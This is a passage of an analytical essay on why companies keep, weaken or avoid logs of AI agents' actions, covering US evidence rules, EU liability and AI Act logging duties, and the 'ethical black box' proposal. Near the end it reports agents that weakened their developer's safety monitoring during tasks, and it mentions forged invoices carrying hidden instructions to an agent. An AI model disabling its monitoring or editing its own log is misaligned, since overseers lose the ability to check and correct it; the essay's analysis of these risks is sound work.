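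Hardware could also help prevent missing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that passes on an agent's tool calls in a protected part of the processor, which could prove to an outsider that the firm hadn't modified it. If every tool call had to go through that software, and the software always logged what it passed on, switching off the log would be much harder. They have not built this yet. Outsiders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the proof, as Sokolov acknowledges. And if the approved software has no field for how long an employee looked, the log will still lack that information, even if the hardware proves that the software was unmodified.

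### Thrift or concealment?

A thin log looks the same whether a company was saving money or hiding something. In January 2023, an American Airlines jet at New York's JFK airport taxied across a runway in front of a Delta jet that was taking off. The American crew flew on to London, and the cockpit voice recorder overwrote its recording of the incident. View from the Wing mentions speculation that the pilots continued to London to lose the recording, but it offers no evidence, and their schedule required the flight anyway.

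ComplexDiscovery's imaginary student makes a similar leap by calling an agent's log the first draft of its operator's defence. The tutor accepts that people design logs and that the design determines what a log can prove, but not that people design logs to avoid blame. The tutor advises asking for the design as well as the log. For the accounting firm, that would mean the list of fields, the retention and sampling settings, and a history of who changed them and when.

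The timing of changes in that history would point towards concealment if, for example, the firm cut its retention period a week after a client first complained. Selective logging would too, since a firm that stores every message for its engineers but drops the approval screens can't be short of storage. Whether the firm had lost evidence before also matters. Airlines could call the loss of a cockpit recording an oversight in 2002, but the excuse was weaker after 20 years of warnings. If the firm says it was protecting privacy, an outsider can ask why it didn't encrypt the messages instead.

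None of these signs is conclusive alone, so an outsider needs several kinds of evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 companies with thin logs made them thin deliberately. Suppose also that 60% of those 20 changed their settings soon after a complaint, and that 15% of the other 80 did so by coincidence. That gives 12 companies of each kind, so a company with this suspicious timing is equally likely to have made its logs thin deliberately or not. If a second, unrelated sign appeared at the same two rates, 80% of the companies with both signs would have done it deliberately.

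Comparing companies also helps, though even an expert regulator can find it hard. NHTSA had data from real EDRs showing that some manufacturers' hardware could already save 20 seconds, yet within 18 months the agency went from dismissing the warning about disabled EDRs to relying on it. Outsiders can't tell how many companies would have switched theirs off.

A client can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing with the firm, before the agent starts work, which fields to log and how long to keep them. The contract could also require the firm to record every change to its logging settings in the same hash chain as the payments, and to send the client the latest fingerprint each day. If the firm stopped saving approval screens, the client could see when, and ask why before any money went missing.

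## What the law does when a log is missing

A client without such a contract has to rely on the general law. Depending on the country and the industry, the accounting firm may have up to three separate duties:

1. To create a record, which means switching on recording before anything has gone wrong.
2. To keep a record that already exists, either for a fixed period or until a dispute is over.
3. To hand a record over to a court, an opponent or a regulator.

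An American airline has all three for its flight data recorders. A company that uses an AI agent often has only the second and third. A court can then punish a company severely for deleting or hiding a log, and do nothing to one that never kept a log.

### Lost evidence in American federal courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic information. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the current version, in force since December 2015, with the drafting committee's notes. The rule is based on a duty that judges had already developed to preserve relevant information once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. It creates no new duty, and it doesn't apply to information that a party lost before that duty began.

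The duty begins once the party has enough warning that a lawsuit is likely and that the information would matter. A letter from the client's lawyer is clearly enough. If the firm discovers that $5 million has gone to a fraudster, that is probably enough too, even if nobody has threatened to sue. A supplier's puzzled email about an unpaid invoice might not be. The committee cautioned judges against hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after the lawsuit may have been vague when it arrived.

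A court has to answer three questions before it can use the rule:

1. Should the party have preserved the information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?

If all three answers are yes, the court's powers depend on the harm done and on the party's intent. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court can draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The court can also dismiss the case, enter judgment against that party without a trial, or tell the jury that it may or must draw the same inference.

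The committee required intent because someone who destroys a log to keep it out of court probably thought it was damaging, but a log lost through carelessness may have been the best evidence in favour of the party that lost it. In that case, an adverse inference could give the other side an advantage that the log itself would not have given them.

Before 2015 the federal appeal courts disagreed about whether mere negligence in losing evidence could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that had allowed it in at least some circumstances. The new rule ended that for electronic information but did not change the law on physical evidence. In some courts, a firm could therefore still face an adverse inference for carelessly losing a signed paper approval, but not for carelessly losing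 the electronic record of a click.

The unravelling argument depended on the audience assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent. Rule 37(e) stops judges and juries from assuming the worst about lost electronic records unless someone proves intent.

A careless party can still face consequences for losing records. If the firm negligently lost the records of what its approval screens displayed but kept an entry recording that an employee had approved the payment, the court could let the client tell the jury about the loss. It could also stop the firm from using the approval entry, since the lost records might have contradicted it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' recovery expenses because it had been negligent.

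### Three firms and one missing log

Suppose three accounting firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each use an AI agent to pay clients' suppliers. On 1 March each agent sends $5 million of a client's money to a fraudster. On 12 April the real suppliers ask for their money, and the clients' lawyers write to the firms the same day.

| | Recording practice | What remained on 12 April | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
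|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Never recorded the agent's messages | Payment entries only | The rule doesn't apply |
| Birch | Deletes messages after 30 days | Nothing from 1 March | No sanction, unless Birch had an earlier warning |
| Cedar | Keeps messages for 90 days | Everything, until a manager deleted it on 14 April | Adverse inference or worse, if the client proves intent and no copy exists |

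Alder never had the messages, so it hasn't lost them. It must hand over any relevant emails, payment entries and saved instructions, and its client can argue that a careful accounting firm would have recorded more. But the client can't use Rule 37(e) to get a presumption that the messages would have hurt Alder. In the model of whether to keep a log, this makes the penalty term S close to zero for a firm like Alder.

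Birch's software deleted the messages on 31 March, 12 days before the lawyer's letter. If Birch had no reason to expect a lawsuit by then, it had no duty to save them. The committee counts the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system in a company's favour, although the company may have to interrupt that routine once it expects a lawsuit.

Suppose instead that the bank had phoned Birch on 10 March to report that the account looked fraudulent. The client could then argue that the duty began that day and that Birch should have suspended the deletion. If Birch forgot, the court could repair the damage to the client's case but couldn't draw an adverse inference. A manager's email suggesting that they "let the 30 days run" would change that, because it would be evidence of intent.

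Cedar is in the worst position because it knew about the dispute and deleted the log two days later. The client still has to prove why Cedar deleted it, and the manager may say that the server was full. If the developer has kept a copy of the messages, the court can use it to replace Cedar's log, and the committee says that the court should then take no further measures under Rule 37(e). A deliberate deletion can therefore go unpunished under this rule if a copy survives. If the developer deletes messages after 30 days by default, though, its copy would have disappeared on the same day as Birch's.

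An adverse inference is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because at worst a firm pays what it would have paid if it had kept the log. Suppose Cedar's log proves that Cedar was entirely at fault, so Cedar would have to pay $5 million if it produced the log. Suppose also that if Cedar deletes the log, there is a 40% chance that the court finds intent and makes Cedar pay in full, and that otherwise Cedar has a 30% chance of losing. Its expected payment is then (0.4 × $5 million) + (0.6 × 0.3 × $5 million), or $2.9 million. To deter a firm that knows it is guilty, the law needs something extra, such as punitive damages, an order to pay costs, or prosecution. Some states also allow a separate claim for destroying evidence, and Rule 37(e) does not affect those claims.

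A careful lawyer who reads only this rule would advise a firm to choose a deletion schedule early, write down the business reason for it, and make sure someone can suspend it. If the firm expects its log to be incriminating, the lawyer would advise it to record less, as long as it decides this well before any dispute. A firm that expects its log to help would be advised to keep it every day. ComplexDiscovery notes that the federal rules of evidence admit records of regularly conducted activity, so a daily log should be easier to use than one put together after a complaint.

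### Refusing to hand over a log

Rule 37 treats a party that has a log and won't produce it more harshly than one that lost it by accident. If the party disobeys a court order to produce the log, the judge can treat disputed facts as established in the other side's favour. The rule also treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. If the party still has the log at trial but doesn't present it, the court can tell the jury that it may count this against the party. That power predates Rule 37(e), and the rule's intent requirement doesn't limit it.

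The duty can extend to records that another company stores. In federal lawsuits, a party has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and a firm may control a log on its developer's servers if its contract entitles it to a copy. ComplexDiscovery treats the status of such logs as open to argument. A deployer that wants certainty can settle the question in the contract.

### Industries with older record-keeping rules

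Some American companies already have to keep certain records whatever technology they use. In a September 2026 podcast about financial companies, *AI compliance*, lawyers from the firm Reed Smith said regulators usually answer that existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has indicated that a chatbot's exchanges with the public count as communications, which brokers often have to keep.

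It is much less clear whether an internal agent's outputs are records. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance check may be one, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. Diana and colleagues say that many financial institutions are accepting more risk than usual because their lawyers don't want to obstruct the use of AI. Some keep the material in their ordinary office software longer than they normally would, in case a regulator later decides it was a record.

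The lawyers advise companies to record chatbots' conversations with customers. Their advice on internal agents is mixed. If a company bans these agents, employees may turn to tools it hasn't approved, and it may then have no log at all.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union deals with missing evidence differently. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took proper care. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into service there, from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

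The new directive expressly treats software as a product. This includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, as the European Union confirms in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in four steps:

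1. The person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the person's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Unlike an American plaintiff who wants an adverse inference, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer meant to hide anything. The court can also require the evidence in an easily understood form. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from existing material, so a court could order a readable timeline drawn from a million log entries. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them.

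But a log that a manufacturer never kept isn't at its disposal, so the third step doesn't seem to apply. The same may be true of a log that it deleted years before anyone complained, although national courts will have to decide. The directive leaves to national law any other sanctions for failing to disclose and the rules on evidence that third parties hold.

Two more presumptions can help a person who has no log to ask for. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage. Under the recitals, this includes a product that lacks the means of logging required by EU or national law. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the person shows that they are likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty, and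 the person doesn't have to explain them.

Suppose an agent that manages a home's heating turns it off during a freezing week, and burst pipes cause €40,000 of damage. The owner shows that the heating went off and that a fault in the agent is the likely reason, so the court presumes a defect. If the developer has a log showing that the owner told the agent to turn everything off, it can rebut the presumption. Without a log, the developer will probably have to pay. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the developer of a consumer agent to log more than Rule 37(e) alone would suggest, even though the log might also prove a real defect.

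The lawyer would also have to consider how long to keep the logs. An injured person has three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A log kept for 30 days won't be much help to either side, but keeping personal messages for ten years would be hard to justify under privacy law.

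### Harms and defendants that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain harms:

- death and physical injury, and damage to mental health if a doctor certifies it;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The rules for property and data differ slightly. If an agent wrecks a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop even if they used it partly for work, but not for any files they used partly for work. If the freelancer has a free backup, the lost files may not count as a loss at all.

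The directive doesn't allow claims for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The accounting firm's client, a business that lost $5 million to a fraudster, would get nothing under it. A private person whose shopping agent paid a fraudster would probably get nothing either. Both would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

The directive also covers only certain defendants, mainly manufacturers of products and components, along with importers and, in some cases, distributors and online platforms. A company that merely uses somebody else's agent isn't covered. It becomes covered if it develops an agent for its own use, puts its own name on one, or substantially modifies one and then supplies it or puts it into service. The developer of the underlying model may then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. These companies can't use a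 contract with each other to reduce what they owe the injured person, so each has a reason to keep logs that help it recover money from the others.

The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022, with rules on disclosure and proof for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI Act's duties to record and keep

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to create a log. Three of its articles apply to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk:

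- Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* sets out.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text.
- Article 26(6) places the same six-month minimum on deployers, again for logs under their control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

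The logs must be kept longer if the system's purpose requires it, but data protection law can require a shorter period. If the six-month minimum applied to Birch, the messages from 1 March would have to be kept until at least 1 September, long after the lawyer's letter.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and monitor its daily operation. For most systems, it doesn't specify what the logs must contain, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the act doesn't prescribe a format either. American car recorders, by contrast, must save 15 listed items.

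For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the act requires logs to include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no similar list requiring an ordinary high-risk agent's provider to record, for example, how long an employee looked at an approval screen. A log with little detail could therefore meet the six-month rule, though leaving out a failed safety check would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of identifying risks.

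The law may also leave a gap when a system can record but its deployer switches recording off. Article 12 concerns the system's ability to record, and Article 26(6) concerns logs the system has already generated. Neither expressly requires a deployer to leave recording on. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could close this gap by including that requirement in the instructions.

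### Why the logging duties don't apply yet

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems listed by use in Annex III of the act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which lists the changes, shows none to the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

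Even after those dates, a system that was already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that wants to avoid logging has a reason to launch before the deadline and then describe every update as minor. Describing an agent's updates as minor may be difficult, because developers often replace the model inside it, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

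The postponement also temporarily weakens the Product Liability Directive. From 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act won't require logging for the systems in Annex III until almost a year later. Until then, a court can't presume that one of these systems is defective because it lacks logging, unless another law requires that logging.

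An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may fill in some of the missing detail. It describes common capabilities and sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. ComplexDiscovery says the final ballot on ISO/IEC 24970 opened on 28 August 2026.

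Companies have to follow a standard like this only if a law or contract requires it. It could still matter in a negligence case, because a client could use it to show what a careful company records. Once it is published, a lawyer would find it harder to defend a log that leaves out fields the standard requires.

### Agents that fall outside these duties

Under the AI Act, a system's intended use determines whether it must keep a log, regardless of how much it can do without supervision. Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that it doesn't cover every AI system in those areas. For AI inside a product, the 2026 regulation narrowed the requirement by excluding systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance,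 unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

The table applies the AI Act, once its duties begin, and the Product Liability Directive to five agents.

| What the agent does | Must someone keep a log under the AI Act? | Can a victim use the Product Liability Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Probably | No, if the harm is discrimination or a lost job |
| Pays a company's suppliers | Probably not | No, because the loss is financial |
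| Refunds an online shop's customers | Probably not | No, because the loss is financial |
| Manages a home's heating | Only if it is a safety component of certain regulated products | Yes, for injury or damage to the home |
| Organises someone's family photos | Probably not | Yes, if it destroys them |

The two laws overlap very little. The agent that ranks applicants would have to keep a log, but applicants it harmed couldn't use the directive. The directive would be open to the owner of the lost photos, though no rule would have required a log to use as evidence. An AI system in a medical device could fall under both laws, and the presumption about missing logging could be powerful in that case.

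The act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who tells an agent to book a holiday has no duty to keep its log.

### What courts have done with AI records

American courts have started to rule on AI prompts and outputs, though mostly not in cases about agents that caused harm. According to ComplexDiscovery, no court had directly ruled on whether an agent's log was authentic by the end of August 2026.

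In the consolidated copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the court first issued a broad order to preserve future data. A narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced it. An order that covers future data comes close to a duty to create a record, because it can make a company keep messages it would otherwise have erased, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The original order gave AI developers a reason to log less, since a company that stores very little has less that a court can order it to preserve. The narrower arrangement weakens that reason because it suggests that a developer can negotiate over which data to keep. A lawyer would advise building systems that can preserve selected records without keeping everything. A deployer's lawyer would check what happens to the firm's messages if somebody sues the developer, because a court order may override a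 promise to delete them.

ComplexDiscovery describes orders in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* and *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* as treating prompts as inputs that a court can order a party to produce. The Shell order is on hold while the district court reviews it, so the law isn't settled.

If other courts follow *Concord*, the accounting firm can't expect to keep its agent's instructions private in a lawsuit. A firm that told its agent to skip identity checks would have a reason to save fewer old versions of its system prompt, though it would have to keep the current one because the agent needs it for every task. A firm that required the checks would want to save every version, with its date. A lawyer would advise both firms to write prompts they would be willing to show a judge.

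Privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, could keep some of this material out of court. But *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided a week apart in 2026, reached opposite results on privilege and AI, so a lawyer can't promise clients that what they type into an AI system about a legal problem will stay secret.

Suppose that the day after the fraud, the accounting firm asks its agent whether the firm was to blame. The answer could be the most damaging document in the case. The safest course is to keep such questions out of the agent's ordinary log and have a lawyer direct the work on a separate system. But the firm would still need some record of the work. In one of ComplexDiscovery's tutorials, the imaginary student concedes that a company which can't reconstruct what its agent did may lose the ability to claim privilege, even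 where it exists. The firm should therefore log who asked the question, on which lawyer's instructions and for what purpose, and restrict access to the answer.

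## How far the comparison with cars and aircraft holds

Where no law or contract requires a log, a company can decide what its agents record. The history of cars and aircraft helps predict that decision only if agents are similar enough to those vehicles. Robotics researchers made the comparison years ago, but they asked what accident investigators would need rather than what companies would want.

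### The "ethical black box"

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously save what the machine sensed and relevant details of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this data to find out why a robot had caused an accident and who was responsible, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. In Robohub's *back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* (2021), Winfield described the proposal as covering "all robots (and AIs)".

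*Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) says that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine accidents thoroughly and in public.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an imaginary case. Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. Its recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking her home's devices and its sensors were producing faulty data. The investigators conclude that a cleaner had almost certainly damaged the sensors by wiping them with disinfectant, as the complex required. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

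Everyone in the story cooperates, but in reality the complex might not want anyone to connect its cleaning rules with the accident, and the manufacturer might not want to explain why the robot reported a technical fault to Rose instead of an engineer. Winfield and colleagues point out that without an investigation, Rose's family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill. They also say that accident investigators usually work separately from anyone trying to assign blame. But courts in the United States and Canada have released cockpit recordings for use in lawsuits, so that separation might not reassure the manufacturer.

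A draft standard followed in 2022, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues). The paper lists four benefits of a standard recorder, including help with debugging, but no legal risks for the company that installs it. The draft requires records of the robot's operation to include the robot's clock time and a checksum (a number for detecting errors in the data), but makes sensor readings, movements, and decisions with their reasons optional. Some of this has a good technical reason, since a robot without a camera can't save pictures, but it would also suit a manufacturer that wanted its recorder to provide little evidence.

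*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to highly automated systems in general, including medical devices and trading software. Its 20 authors included an executive of the reinsurer Swiss Re and a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. They paid more attention to incentives. For example, insurers could refuse to cover a system without continuous logs, and governments could offer tax benefits to companies that had independent audits.

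Falco and colleagues didn't call for government mandates, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). They expected insurers, courts and customers to push companies into adopting their proposals. But they also favoured mandatory publication of anonymised recorder data. Polinsky and Shavell's work on mandatory disclosure suggests that this could lead some companies to record less.

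Falco and colleagues mention the legal risk once, when they suggest compensating victims without requiring proof of fault, so that companies can learn from their mistakes "rather than hiding them for fear of litigation". They don't examine which companies would have the most to fear, or whether those companies would record less.

### The argument in premises

The prediction about agent logs depends on three premises:

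1. Parties keep records they expect to gain from, and resist or weaken records they expect to lose from.
2. In cars and aircraft, that expectation depended on who controlled the record, whom it blamed and where someone could use it as evidence.
3. Companies that deploy agents are in a similar position.

If all three are true, the same factors should predict what deployers do with their logs.

The premise about expected gain isn't always true. Some companies keep sparse logs without any expectation of gain, because nobody changed the default settings. The premise also becomes empty if "gain" includes anything a company might care about, since whatever the company does will then seem to confirm it. Testing the premise would require estimating the gain, for example from the company's contracts and past disputes, before looking at its logs.

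### Cheap parts and government orders

Cars and aircraft may carry recorders for other reasons. Car recorders may have spread because they were a cheap by-product of airbags, and aircraft recorders may have spread because governments required them after crashes, regardless of what airlines and pilots wanted.

The by-product explanation explains well how recording in cars began, but not why some manufacturers fitted airbags without recorders, or why Toyota came to rely on recorder data it had once dismissed.

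Government orders explain much more about the use of recorders in aircraft than in cars. In 1947 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American regulator, ordered airlines to install a device that continuously recorded altitude and vertical acceleration. It had to be in the rear of the aircraft, protected from jarring and fire. The Board withdrew the order in 1948 because no suitable recorder was available, and had abandoned an earlier requirement in 1944 for the same reason. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day, The Black Box Proved Its Worth*, a 1957 ruling introduced the requirement that lasted. The Australian government also made recorders compulsory after a fatal crash, despite pilots' objections.

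Control, blame and use in evidence don't explain very well why airliners have recorders. The argument can explain almost any outcome if it treats every government order as the act of another party pursuing its interests. This weakens the possible reply that regulators are parties too, and that they wanted evidence that wouldn't be used to blame them.

The three factors better explain the disputes about what recorders should save and who could use the data. Pilots in Australia and the United States had to accept the recorders, but they fought over how courts and employers could use the recordings. Cars fit this pattern too, since the hardest arguments were about which data recorders had to save and who could access it.

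The premise therefore needs narrowing. Cost and law largely determined whether cars and aircraft had recorders, while control, blame and use in evidence had more influence on what the recorders stored and who had access to it. The narrower premise still fits agents, because most software already produces some kind of log, so deployers usually have to decide how much to save, for how long and for whom, rather than whether to log at all.

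### How much two histories can establish

Two histories are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent. The National Transportation Safety Board campaigned for recorders in both cars and aircraft, and carmakers could see what had happened to pilots. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the three factors matter, and judges each history to be twice as likely if they do. The two histories would raise that chance to 80% if they were independent, but only to 67% if the second added nothing new.

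Even these figures may be too generous, because histories used to pick out the three factors can't also serve as a fresh test of them. Cars and aircraft are also famous for their recorders, and an industry in which recorders never became standard might show that other factors mattered more.

Factory robots could be a useful case. A robot is believed to have first killed a worker in 1979. Winfield and colleagues cite an American count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, and say that accident statistics are surprisingly hard to find. Yet in 2017 Winfield and Jirotka still had to argue that robots should have a recorder. This alone doesn't show whether factory owners feared the evidence, saw no use for it or never considered it.

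The best test would study AI agents directly. Suppose two accounting firms buy the same agent software at the same price, but only one has a contract under which the developer pays for the model's mistakes if the firm can prove them. If the argument is right, that firm will keep more detailed logs. If a large sample of such pairs showed no difference, cost and default settings would explain how much firms log better than blame does.

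### Who writes the log

Sokolov points out that a flight data recorder gets much of its credibility from people outside the airline. A manufacturer builds and seals it, and an independent investigator supervises its opening. Sokolov compares an agent's log to a logbook the crew writes. The agent's log may be honest, but readers have to trust the company whose software produced it.

A company that controls its agents' logs has less to fear from them, so it is more likely to keep them, but the logs are less likely to be trustworthy. Cars have the same problem, because a carmaker such as Tesla designs the recorder whose data may later be used to blame its own software. In this respect agents resemble cars more than aircraft. A company that wants outsiders to believe its log can make it tamper-evident.

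### Logs that companies need every day

Some kind of log is much more likely for agents than it was for cars or aircraft, because a company may need its agent's log for everyday work, such as fixing a fault or sending a customer the right bill. An airline can fly for years without opening a cockpit voice recorder. Falco and colleagues note that financial trading systems already record every trade for ordinary business reasons.

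But a business may not need the same log as an investigator. Falco and colleagues add that trading records may have to include more detail about how software contributed to each decision. A company that charges for an agent by the token needs to know how many tokens a customer used, but it doesn't need the messages. Engineers need much more detail for debugging, though often only for the few days it takes to fix a fault. So daily use is a strong reason to expect agent logs, but a weaker reason to expect logs that would settle a dispute a year later.

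### Other people's data

A car's event data recorder saves a few numbers about one driver, and a cockpit voice recorder mostly captures employees at work. An agent's log can contain a lot of information about customers and strangers. Ezell and colleagues note that it may include browser history, location and personal details. A robot's recorder can be even more intrusive. Pepper, a robot that talks to people, has four microphones and two cameras, and Winfield and colleagues expect its recorder to save samples of sound and pictures. In a private home, these recordings would include much that has nothing to do with an accident.

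As early as 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* supported the ethical black box but said more research was needed on what it should record, over what period, and how to keep the data private.

Privacy law pushes companies to delete data. European data protection law generally lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. People can often ask a company to erase their data, although it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. That exception is much more helpful to a company that expects a particular dispute than to one that wants to keep every customer's messages for ten years in case a customer sues.

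This makes a full, long-lasting log less likely for AI agents than for cars and aircraft. It also gives companies a respectable reason to delete logs they fear.

The best reply is that privacy law is a reason to delete particular data, not the whole log. After 90 days, the accounting firm could delete the text of invoices and messages but keep the result of each identity check, the version of the system prompt, and the time and outcome of each approval. An employee's number in these records is still personal data, but the firm has a clear reason to keep it. If a client later discovered a fraud, the shorter record could show whether the agent had run the identity check.

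It couldn't show whether the forged invoice contained hidden instructions to the agent, because the firm would have deleted the invoice's text. For that kind of attack, privacy and evidence do conflict, and the firm has to choose how long to keep the text. Ezell and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict by putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving complete logs only to investigators who need them.

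Trade secrets also give companies a reason to avoid logs, but mainly to avoid sharing them, since a company can keep a log private. A log may record a system prompt that took months to write, and a competitor could learn from it. Ezell and colleagues say that developers already have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents.

### Harm that leaves no wreck

Everyone knows something went wrong when an airliner crashes, but a good applicant whom an agent leaves off a shortlist may never find out. The robot in Rose's story had been losing its connection for up to a day, and nobody dealt with it until she fell.

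This changes the model of the accounting firm and the developer, in which the chance of a serious incident was 2% a year with or without a log. Suppose that other incidents go unnoticed, and that a log would reveal enough of them to raise the chance of a claim to 6%. The loss is still $5 million, and the chance of paying without a log is still 30%.

| | Accounting firm (at fault in 60% of incidents) | Developer (at fault in 20%) |
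|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without a log | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected payment with a log | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Operating benefit minus cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net value of the log per year | −$140,000 | −$20,000 |

In the original example, the log was worth $20,000 a year to the developer, but now it costs them $20,000 a year. With these numbers, the developer breaks even if the log doubles the chance of a claim, and loses money if it raises the chance any further. So even a company that is rarely at fault may prefer not to have a log if it would mostly reveal harm that nobody else would have noticed. Crash recorders never had this effect to the same degree, because people usually know about the crash before they open the recorder.

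One reply is that an agent's mistakes often hurt the company that uses it. A shop whose agent refunds $1,800 for a $180 coffee machine loses its own money, so it will want to find such mistakes. Another is that a log reveals nothing until someone reads it, and outsiders usually ask for one only after they have noticed a problem. These replies are fairly convincing for payments, because money leaves traces in bank accounts. They are weaker for hiring, because the company doesn't bear the rejected applicant's loss and the applicant has nothing like a bank statement to check.

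### Small failures and quick updates

Crashes are rare, but an agent that handles thousands of refunds may make small mistakes every day. Frequent mistakes make logging more likely, because engineers use the log more and the company has more disputes to settle. People do record minor failures in large numbers when they have reason to. Winfield and colleagues report that staff in England's health service record more than two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death. But they also say that safety teams usually keep such information out of disciplinary processes so that staff will speak openly. As far as is known, few deployers have promised anyone that protection.

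A company that has frequent failures also learns what its log is likely to prove. If it was at fault in 60 of 100 separate incidents, it can be fairly confident that it will be at fault in 50% to 70% of incidents over the long run. An airline with one serious accident in 30 years can't make such an estimate. A careful deployer will learn that its log helps, but a careless one may find that it should record less. Frequent failures therefore make companies' choices better informed, but they won't always lead to more logging, as the optimistic view suggests they will.

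Changing what a car recorder saves can require new hardware, but an agent's developer can add or remove a log field in an ordinary software update. This makes a good log more likely to appear once a company wants one, but less likely to last if the company changes its mind. The best protection against that risk is a contract that sets in advance which fields the log must include.

### When the agent can affect its own log

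Drivers and pilots can't usually rewrite the data that a recorder saves about them, but an agent may be able to change things on the computer that stores its log while it works. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's October account of agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A log could therefore be incomplete even if the developer and deployer both wanted a full one.

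This makes a reliable log less likely than in cars and aircraft, although it also gives companies a stronger reason to want one. But people have interfered with recorders too. Pilots can cut the power to a cockpit voice recorder, and some haulage companies have tampered with tachographs. In both cases, the solution is to keep the recorder out of reach of whoever it records.

For the ethical black box, Winfield and colleagues require data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder never affects what the robot does. They admit that they break this rule when they propose that a robot consult its recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", because its control system would then need access to the recorder. A company that lets an agent look up its past actions has the same problem. It could give the agent a separate copy to read and store the original where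 the agent has no permission to change it.

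## Which parties can be expected to keep, resist or weaken agent logs

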